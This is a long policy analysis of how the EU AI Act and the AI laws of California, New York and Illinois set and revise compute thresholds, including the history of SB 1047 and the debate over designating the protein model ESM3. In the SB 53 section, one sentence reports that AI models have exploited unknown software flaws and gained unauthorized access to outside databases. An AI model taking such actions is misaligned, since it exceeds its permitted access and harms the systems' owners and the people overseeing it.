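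The legal basis for considering a model's reach is better than critics might expect, because the legislature itself told the Commission to do so. An annex to the Act lists the number of registered users among the criteria for designation, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It is less clear whether reach could be enough without advanced capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act as making high-impact capabilities essential to systemic risk. On that reading, popularity could strengthen the case for designating a model only if it already had those capabilities. A recital suggests otherwise by mentioning market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the Act's definition ties systemic risk to those capabilities.

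Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion based only on reach would extend the duties to weaker models and more providers, and might distract from the dangers of frontier models. They add that the regulator would need experts on social bias as well as on weapons and cyberattacks. They show how the criterion could work but leave open whether the benefits justify it.

### ESM3, a specialized model below the threshold

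A model can also be dangerous in a narrow field without being large or popular. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) make this argument about ESM3, a family of protein-design models, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. ESM3 predicts the rest of a protein's sequence, structure or function from the part a user provides. Scientists can use it to design medicines, but Qureshi and colleagues worry that it could also help someone design a biological weapon.

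They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so small improvements multiply. If a tool raised the chance of success at each of four steps by a fifth, the overall chance would roughly double. But the ratings are their own judgments, which no experiment tested. They also cite researchers who think current biological models are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

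ESM3's training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, but the Commission could designate it anyway. The harder obstacle is that a model must first count as general-purpose, and the Act doesn't say whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. The Commission's guidelines use two indicators of a general-purpose model: training compute above 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 meets the first, but it generates proteins. Yet the Act's annex gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs to consider in a designation, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind.

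Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines to match. They also consider using other laws, such as export controls, or amending the Act so that a model could be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose. They say an amendment would be more robust but slow.

The paper's compute figure needs a correction that affects the argument. The paper attributes 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smallest version of the model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. Biohub's *ESM3*, the project's own page, gives over 10²⁴ FLOP for the version with 98 billion parameters. Arithmetic supports Biohub's attribution. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the model, lists 771 billion unique training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through that data would take the small version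 about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it would need around 165 passes to reach the paper's figure. The large version would need between two and three.

Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the small version, because anyone can copy it and run it without the safety filters on the larger ones. If its total compute is really anywhere near 6.5 × 10²¹, it falls below the 10²³ indicator as well as failing the language test. Removing the language requirement from the guidelines might then cover the large version, which users can reach only through a filtered service, but not the small one.

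Lawmakers who worry about biological models could give them their own threshold, which could cover those models without lowering the general threshold for every chatbot. As Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The largest ESM3 model exceeds that threshold about tenfold.

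### What critics can fairly take from the proposals

The study on compute recommends covering fewer models, but three of its companions offer additional grounds for classifying a model as a systemic risk. One is the study on reach. In another, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose combining a model's scores on many tests and comparing the result with a reference model chosen by the regulator. They advise updating the method every six months. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes adding safety tests to the capability tests. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ and adopted all three, it might cover more models than before, so critics are right to look at the whole set of criteria.

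The reach proposal would also affect companies outside the systemic-risk tier. Röttger and colleagues expect that hundreds of providers would have to report user numbers so that the regulator could identify a few very popular models. R Street had made a similar prediction about SB 1047. Röttger and colleagues don't address whether the Act allows the regulator to demand those reports.

The advice to match coverage to the regulator's staff restrains a small office, but an office that grew could use it to justify a lower threshold. The budget argument for mission creep was weak for SB 1047, but it would be stronger if a larger staff became an accepted reason to cover more models. A fixed target of 10 to 20 models avoids this problem, provided nobody revises the target whenever the office hires.

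Critics could object most strongly to the route that Qureshi and colleagues suggest for ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Commission can revise its guidelines on its own. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, but a broader reading of "general-purpose" in a guidance document would avoid that check. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

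Still, these are proposals by outside experts, and none of them changes which models the law covers. Counting them as mission creep would mean holding a regulator responsible for advice it hasn't taken. In the ESM3 case, the Act's definition was ambiguous, and the Commission interpreted it narrowly in its guidelines, leaving biological models out.

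## The case for leaving the line to the legislature, and what California and New York chose

Experts can estimate how much computation a dangerous ability takes, but they cannot determine by measurement whether a threshold should track that ability or the frontier. That depends on how much risk the public will accept from an older model and how much work it will require of companies to reduce that risk. Supporters of legislative control can fairly call this a political trade-off. They think experts should measure and advise, but elected lawmakers should decide who has legal duties.

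Legislators can also change the duties and the coverage together. While amending SB 53 in 2025, California legislators raised the annual revenue threshold for its heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped mandatory outside audits (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, September 2025). If they later want to include smaller companies, they can write lighter duties for them in the same bill, whereas an agency that controls only the threshold has to apply the existing duties to every company it adds.

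A bill is also easier to notice than a revised definition in a regulation. SB 53 had hearings, recorded votes and a published list of supporters and opponents. Agencies usually take public comments before they change a rule, but commenters can't vote the officials out.

Legislative control offers less protection against the scenario Dean Ball described for SB 1047, in which a regulator makes itself useful to powerful groups and grateful legislators expand its authority. An agency that can only recommend changes can still recommend wider coverage every year, but each time it would have to persuade both houses and the governor, and opponents would have a chance to defeat the proposal.

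### The cost of waiting for a bill

The main drawback of leaving the threshold to the legislature is delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, partly because of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The draft report itself favored thresholds that officials could change easily. BCLP's law-firm commentary, *From veto to victory*, quotes its call for thresholds to be "readily updated to avoid ossification".

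California's timetable illustrates the delay. The state took public comments on SB 53's definitions until June 1, 2026, and the first official recommendation is due by January 1, 2027. If legislators passed a bill that year, it would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, 19 months after comments closed. If training compute grew four- to five-fold a year, it would increase about nine to thirteen times over those 19 months. Legislators can act faster by passing an urgency bill, but that requires a two-thirds vote.

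A crowded session, a dispute over an unrelated part of the law or a governor's veto could also leave an outdated threshold in place for years without anyone having to defend that outcome, since nobody decided on it.

Legislators also borrow numbers from one another and may not recheck them. California put the placeholder figure from President Biden's executive order into law in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed in 2026. But a shared number makes compliance simpler for companies, which is a legitimate reason to copy it.

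But a legislature can move quickly when its leaders and the governor already agree. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. On March 27, 2026, she signed the changes, which replaced the act's whole text before any developer had to comply with it. That speed depended on a bargain over her signature, so it's weak evidence that legislators would act as quickly on a routine update.

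### SB 53's two lines

SB 53 puts developers into two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started a training run that it intends to take past that number. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The law doesn't adjust either figure automatically.

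Every frontier developer must publish basic information with a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, these developers must also send the Office a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

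The revenue threshold exempts some developers from the heavier duties, as a higher compute threshold might have done. A start-up that trains above 10²⁶ operations but earns $50 million a year has to publish the basic information, but not a risk plan. But revenue measures a company's ability to comply, not the danger of its model, so a well-funded laboratory with few sales would also escape the heavier duties.

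SB 53 also avoids much of the trouble over fine-tuning that made SB 1047 so contentious. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the compute total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A start-up might make a small change to an open model that someone else trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model is above the threshold, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. That wording appears to exclude the start-up, and SB 53 has no separate fine-tuning threshold that an official could lower.

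### The power that legislators took out

SB 53 nearly let California's Attorney General change its compute threshold. Under the version of July 8, 2025, the 10²⁶ figure would have defined a "large developer" until the start of 2027. After that, the Attorney General could have replaced the figure by regulation and revised it every year. If the Attorney General did nothing, 10²⁶ would have stayed in force.

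The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes several limits on this power. The definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". The Attorney General also had to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, consult industry, academics and the open-source community, and favor simple definitions that outsiders could verify. If possible, developers should be able to tell before training whether the law would apply to them.

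The most important limit was that the Attorney General could not add smaller developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, to the definition without a new law. If the Attorney General concluded that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the next step was to send the Legislature a report with a proposal.

For example, suppose a wealthy laboratory used better methods to match the best models with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The Attorney General could have lowered the threshold to include it, but would have had to exclude a struggling start-up with an equally capable model. The Attorney General could also have raised the threshold to exempt companies that had fallen behind. This arrangement addressed the fear that a regulator would gradually extend the rules to start-ups, while keeping some of the speed that defenders of a movable threshold want.

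The limit still left room for judgment, because someone had to decide which companies were well-resourced and which were at the frontier. At the July hearing, the committee proposed a $100 million revenue minimum to protect smaller start-ups. That would have given the courts a firmer limit to enforce. The power was also broader than the one Anthropic had suggested for SB 1047, which would have let officials raise the threshold but never lower it.

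The clause was gone by September, and the Assembly committee listed its removal among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents' concerns. The committee still recorded Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet as opposed unless legislators amended the bill further. It cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill.

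The law's opening findings keep the Attorney General clause's warning about smaller or less advanced developers but leave the whole response to the legislature. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may someday pose significant catastrophic risk, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

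### A first recommendation due on January 1, 2027

The California Department of Technology's annual review, which replaced the Attorney General's power, covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department weighs nearly the same factors as the Attorney General would have, so the main change was that the Legislature decides.

The law also sets goals for the department's recommendations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the model definition should fit models at the frontier, and the top tier should fit "well-resourced frontier developers". The department must also follow a federal definition where one exists and is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10²⁷ operations, for instance, the department would need a good reason to recommend a different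 one.

The choice of adviser weakens the argument that regulators widen their reach to gain larger budgets. The department mainly oversees the state's own technology projects. Developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General brings the lawsuits, so wider coverage would give the department little except more to review. But the department also lacks the detailed knowledge of frontier companies that an enforcing agency would gain.

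There was no public sign of a first recommendation by August 2026, when California's register of agency reports still showed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Legislature can't act on a recommendation before its 2027 session, because the governor's deadline for signing the year's bills was September 30, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

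*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Mandatory standards would be a large change for SB 53, which is based mostly on disclosure. They would not by themselves extend the law to new developers, since only the Legislature can change its definitions.

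Supporters of the current design expect the disclosures to improve later decisions of this kind. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to policies that may not work. It also reports that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also describes the law as a useful source of information for legislators, but raises concerns about the definition of a frontier model.

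That is a good argument for starting with modest rules, but the evidence will come mainly from companies already above the threshold. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. If the next dangerous model comes from a developer well below 10²⁶ operations, this law may give the state little information about it.

### New York's new office

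New York gave its officials more power, but not over the threshold. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she complained that it imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the March amendments answered her objections by bringing the Act closer to California's law.

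The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, that reports to the department's superintendent. Some duties are stricter than California's, such as the requirement that developers report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

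The office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds they would improve safety and transparency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's authority as broad. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from another law firm, calls some of the Act's provisions a marked departure from California's.

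The office still can't change the two figures, because they are in the statute and a rule can't override it. Another section limits the Act to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York. A rule requiring reports about a 10²⁵-FLOP model would therefore be hard to defend in court.

But the office could narrow the difference between the two tiers. The section on new reporting requirements doesn't limit them to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so its wording would let the office require a smaller frontier developer to report information that only large ones must provide today. The Act would still cover the same developers, but some of the heavier duties would apply to more of them without a vote by the legislature. This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to letting a regulator widen its reach by its own decision.

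Unlike the fees in SB 1047's early drafts, New York's charges divide the full cost of administering the Act among large frontier developers. If the cost is $6 million a year and six companies split it equally, each pays $1 million. If a seventh company joins, each pays about $857,000, and the office receives no more than before. An official who wanted a larger budget would gain nothing by adding companies, but might gain by finding more work to do. The section on these charges does not cap the office's costs. If the budget theory of bureaucracy is right, the office's duties should grow while the set of companies it covers stays the same.

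The office is too new to test that. On September 21, Newsday reported its first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November the office had a name, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and had opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by January 1, 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

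Spangler reports that Hochul said New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The office's express power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, so requiring a kill switch would probably need a new law. If DIGIT tried to require one by rule under the existing Act, critics would have a strong example of a regulator stretching its powers.

From 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with any updates it recommends to the Act. Unlike California's Department of Technology, the office would advise on the coverage of a law it administers. It should know the companies better, but it also has a greater stake in what the law covers.

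### Illinois adds audits and leaves the threshold alone

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. It was the third such state law and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again uses 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and gives no official the power to change either. The state's emergency management agency administers the Act and charges large developers for the cost, as in New York. Starting in 2029, the agency's annual report must include recommended updates to the Act, "if any". A February 2026 Illinois bill with the same title would have assigned a separate technology department to review the definitions, much as California does. The enacted version omits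 that assignment and lists no factors to weigh, so a report that doesn't mention the threshold would seem to satisfy it.

The Illinois law differs slightly in wording from the California and New York laws, which could matter to companies that modify other developers' models. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and omits the other two laws' words about how much compute that person has used or intends to use. A start-up fine-tuning a very large open model would therefore have a slightly weaker argument that it falls outside the Illinois law. The Attorney General and the courts would have to settle the question, so a fixed number still leaves officials something to interpret.

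The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ mostly in what developers must do and how much discretion officials have over it. The table compares their rules for changing the compute and revenue thresholds, and includes the Attorney General clause that California dropped.

| Law | Who may change the thresholds | In which direction | With whose consent | Who advises |
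|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General, from 2027 | Up or down, but without adding less well-resourced developers or those well behind the frontier | No new vote needed within those limits | Industry, academics, the open-source community and government bodies |
| California, SB 53 as enacted | Legislature | Either | Governor, or enough votes to override a veto | Department of Technology, every year from January 2027 |
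| New York, RAISE Act | Legislature; DIGIT may add reporting duties | Either | Governor, or enough votes to override a veto | DIGIT, every year from January 2028 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Legislature | Either | Governor, or enough votes to override a veto | Emergency management agency, every year from January 2029 |

The threshold is hard to raise because three legislatures control it. Suppose California raised its figure to 10²⁷ operations in 2027. A large developer with a model trained on 5 × 10²⁶ would no longer have duties for that model under SB 53, but it still would in New York and Illinois, and most developers would rather follow one set of procedures than withdraw from a large state. If California lowered its figure to 10²⁵, that change alone would put new duties on developers who sell across the country. The lowest threshold in any large state therefore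 tends to become the national one, even though no regulator has moved it. Companies could avoid this only if the states raised their thresholds together or Congress set one for all of them.

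## What SB 1047 would have let the new body change

California, New York and Illinois all set their compute thresholds in statute. SB 1047 would have let officials change its thresholds, and most of the critics' forecasts were about how officials would use that power. Legislators amended the bill eight times between March 20 and July 3, 2024, and again in August, changing the officials' power along the way. Some of the best-known warnings were about a version of the bill that lasted about two months.

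### Spring 2024: guidance on coverage

The bill Senator Wiener introduced on February 7 would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology, according to *California’s SB-1047* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks, with no minimum training cost.

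The Division would have reviewed developers' annual safety certificates, advised the Attorney General on violations, accredited outside certifiers, published anonymized incident reports and written safety guidance. A developer that couldn't rule out dangerous abilities before training would have had to implement all the applicable guidance, which would have made it much like a binding rule for that developer.

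The April 16 text gives the Division fourteen duties, including monitoring "the functioning of markets for artificial intelligence models", running confidential forums where developers could share safety practices, and appointing a committee to advise the Governor on when AI might justify a state of emergency. The Division could also charge fees up to the reasonable cost of its work. Critics who called the mandate sprawling had a good case against this version.

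The Division would have had less power over which models were covered. By July 1, 2026, it would have had to issue guidance on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for deciding whether a model was covered, and review it at least every two years. The guidance couldn't change the 10²⁶ figure, so Dean Ball overstated the Division's formal power when he warned in May that it could change the threshold. But the bill didn't name the benchmarks for its performance test, so the Division's choice of tests would probably have settled many borderline cases.

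The performance test could also have widened coverage without anyone deciding to widen it. By May, it compared new models with what 10²⁶ operations could achieve "in 2024". If better methods had halved the compute needed for that performance every year, a model trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations would have met the test in 2027, and one trained with about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in 2030. Small companies would have had good reason to worry about this version, even if the Division had not wanted to expand.

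Legislators removed the performance test on June 5. That version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and its computing power cost more than $100 million. It also omitted the market monitoring and the confidential forums. The Division could still charge fees, but its only role on coverage would be to issue guidance on relevant "information".

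### June 2024: a committee adds the power

Two weeks later, legislators on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting the Division update the thresholds by regulation from 2027. The proposal appears in the committee's analysis for a June 18 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

The committee gave reasons why the main threshold might need to be lowered or raised. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations, the scale of the most advanced models at the time, might one day be able to cause mass casualties, while models trained with 10²⁶ operations might prove harmless.

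The committee was more worried about fine-tuning. The June 5 text treated a modified model as new only if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The committee replaced this percentage with a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which the Division could change. A company whose fine-tuning reached that threshold would take over responsibility for the model from its original developer.

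The committee suspected that the figure was too high. According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said a model's behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. If every token took the same amount of computation, fine-tuning a model that cost $139 million to train on that many tokens would cost about two dollars.

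This reasoning could have justified a very large cut to the fine-tuning threshold, and the $100 million minimum did not apply to fine-tuned models. Any cut would also have moved duties from a large laboratory to whoever modified its model.

The committee recognized that the Division would now decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. It therefore put the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models and moved it to the Government Operations Agency, the Department of Technology's parent agency. The Governor would appoint three board members, subject to Senate confirmation, with one each from academia, industry and the open-source community. The Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one more.

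The California Legislature's July 3 text kept this structure. The Division would update both compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, so that the law applied to the models posing "the greatest risk" of critical harm. It would still review certificates, write guidance, draft model jury instructions and charge fees up to its reasonable costs. Developers would now have to consider its guidance rather than implement it.

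Orrick (2024) warned businesses that month that the annual updates might expand the bill's reach. The committee had described the Division's discretion as "considerably constrained", partly because the Division couldn't change the $100 million minimum. The committee was right about newly trained models, but Orrick's warning was more accurate for fine-tuned models.

### August 2024: the Division goes and the board grows

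In its July letter asking legislators to abolish the Division, Anthropic also proposed counting a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

Wiener's amendments of August 15 met some of these requests. They removed the Division, which Nathan Calvin described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to stakeholders who feared "excessive institutional overhead". Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. The Government Operations Agency would take over updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing regulations for auditors. Developers would send their compliance statements to the Attorney General.

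The final text gave the agency no power to charge fees, which further weakened the budget argument for mission creep.

Legislators adopted Anthropic's $10 million minimum for fine-tuning but left out its alternative minimum of 10 percent of the original model's cost. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's version would have exempted any fine-tuning run under $100 million, ten times the limit in the final bill. Legislators also let the agency lower the compute thresholds, although Anthropic had wanted it to have the power only to raise them. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between its own proposal and the original bill.

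The Division would only have advised auditors, but the agency would have gained the power to write binding rules for them. Developers would have had to hire an auditor every year to check compliance with the whole bill, including its requirement of "reasonable care". Anthropic expected this to work without unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, but considered the wording ambiguous. It urged the state not to "commandeer" the bill's provisions for unrelated goals, a concern about the agency's remit rather than its coverage.

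In an August 19 letter to the Assembly Speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

The Board of Frontier Models grew to nine members and would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. The Governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: one member from industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members.

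The bill barred board members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. It also required them to be free of outside influence, but let whoever appointed them remove them at any time. Elected officials could therefore have replaced members for approving an unpopular change to a threshold or for refusing to approve one.

Legislators also gave critics more to worry about by changing which models officials were told to target, from those posing the "greatest risk" in the July text to those posing "significant risk" in the final text. If ten models were dangerous but two were far more so, the final wording would have supported covering all ten, whereas the July wording would have favored covering the two. The agency could also have argued more easily for lowering a threshold when dangerous abilities began to take less compute, even if the frontier had moved far ahead.

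### The rule that passed

The California Legislature passed the bill on August 28 and 29. Until 2027, it would have covered two kinds of model:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a computing cost of more than $10 million

The bill required the agency to issue regulations updating the two compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The agency had to consider the amount of compute used for models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and advice from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. If it missed the deadline, the original definition would apply until it adopted a regulation.

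The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which were written into the statute and would have risen with California's consumer prices from 2026. It also could not have set the price of compute. Each developer would have made a reasonable estimate of its compute cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a company with its own cheap chips would have used the same prices as one that rented them.

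### What $100 million buys

The cost minimum works like a second compute threshold, which moves with the price of computing. Let M be the minimum cost in dollars, p the price of renting one chip for an hour, and s the number of useful operations the chip performs each second. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the minimum cost buys this much compute:

F = 3,600 × s × M / p

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that run costs about $139 million. The $100 million minimum would pay for 50 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

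At those prices, the agency could have widened coverage slightly by lowering the main threshold from 10²⁶ to 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Lowering it further would have added nothing, because any run below that level would have cost less than $100 million. The table shows how this limit changes with chip prices and speeds, leaving out the inflation adjustment.

| Price per chip-hour | Useful operations per second | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations for $100 million | Operations for $10 million |
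|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | $208 million | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| $2.00 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | $139 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| $1.44 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | $100 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| $2.00 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | $69 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| $1.00 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | $35 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |

Once chips of the original speed rent for $1.44 an hour, lowering the main threshold below 10²⁶ has no effect. If chips become twice as fast and rent for $1 an hour, a model needs about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations to reach the minimum cost. The agency could then narrow coverage by setting a threshold above that figure, but it couldn't widen coverage. If a shortage instead raised the price of chips of the original speed to $3 an hour, the agency could widen coverage by lowering the threshold as far as 4.8 × 10²⁵.

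Mowshowitz wrote that the compute threshold could exempt otherwise covered models, "but not the reverse". That is true only once 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million or less. Until then, the agency could have lowered the threshold to add some models costing over $100 million that the original threshold left out.

The agency would have had more room to change the fine-tuning threshold. In the $2 example, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million, while the $10 million minimum buys only 7.2 × 10²⁴. The agency could therefore have cut the threshold by about three quarters and covered companies spending between $10 million and $42 million on a run. It would have kept that option unless the price of computing fell to less than about a quarter of that level. Calvin was right that smaller runs would never create duties under the bill, but an agency decision could still have brought a well-funded start-up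 under the law.

Even with the $100 million minimum, the bill could also have covered more developers as their budgets grew. If three developers spent more than that on a training run one year and thirty did a few years later, the bill could have covered all thirty. The Assembly committee had the opposite worry, that computing would become so cheap that dangerous models would cost less than the minimum. It said legislators might then have to change the amount.

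### Warnings that the amendments overtook

When a16z complained on August 2 of "unchecked discretion", the bill already had a supervising board and a list of factors to consider. The complaint was exaggerated for newly trained models but closer to the truth for fine-tuned ones until Wiener added the $10 million minimum on August 15.

R Street's claim that the Division would define its own scope also fits the summer text best. In spring the Division could influence coverage only through guidance, and by September the bill had dropped it. The Government Operations Agency would still have had some say over scope, but mainly for models that were expensive to train or modify. Predictions that the regulator would extend the law to hobbyists and small start-ups no longer matched the bill.

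Ball's later complaint, that the Division survived in all but name, fared better, because the agency would have written binding rules for auditors.

The critics could also point out that a later Legislature could have cut the cost minimum to, say, $20 million, perhaps on the agency's advice. That would have widened the law's coverage, but elected lawmakers would have had to vote for it, and they could have done so whether or not officials controlled the compute thresholds.

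### The veto and the unused power

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and could keep pace with them.

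The governor rejected the bill partly because it covered too little, although its best-known critics had feared it would reach too far. The cost minimum that reassured start-ups made his objection harder to answer, because it would have excluded inexpensive models whatever compute threshold the agency chose. At the prices in the example, the 10²⁴ operations used to train the protein-design model ESM3 would cost about $1.4 million, too little for the bill to cover it. The bill protected employees of covered developers who reported dangers from their employers' smaller models, but it put no safety duties on those models.

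In his veto message, Governor Newsom did not object to letting officials change the threshold, so the veto is weak evidence that he shared the critics' fear. However, SB 53, which he signed a year later, only lets officials recommend changes.

The bill's history shows how much officials could have widened coverage under each version, and that legislators narrowed this power when companies and open-source developers complained. It can't show how the agency would have used the power. Nobody appointed the agency's board, so it never had to defend a threshold after an accident or respond to a company lobbying for an exemption. The bill is therefore not evidence of either mission creep or restraint by regulators.

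Even if Newsom had signed SB 1047, there would be little record to judge as of December 2026. The nine-member board would have existed for less than a year, and the agency's first regulations would not be due until January 1, 2027.

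## What the European Commission may change, and what it has done

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the kind of power that SB 1047 would have given a California agency. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By December 2026, the Commission had therefore had sixteen months to use that power.

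The powers to change the threshold and designate models belong to the Commission, whose members are politicians, one from each EU country. Its AI Office supervises developers day to day but can't use either power in its own name. This somewhat weakens the argument that regulators widen their reach to get bigger budgets, because officials who might gain staff from wider coverage need the agreement of commissioners who must also consider trade, industry and relations with national governments.

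### How a model enters the systemic-risk tier

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It also belongs there if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is part of the first route. Once a model's training compute passes it, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer has to show that it poses no systemic risk. A model below the threshold isn't necessarily exempt. If a developer matched the world's best models with only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its model would meet the capability test without any decision by the Commission, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. Few developers would want to do so, so in practice the threshold mostly determines which models are classified as posing systemic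 risk.

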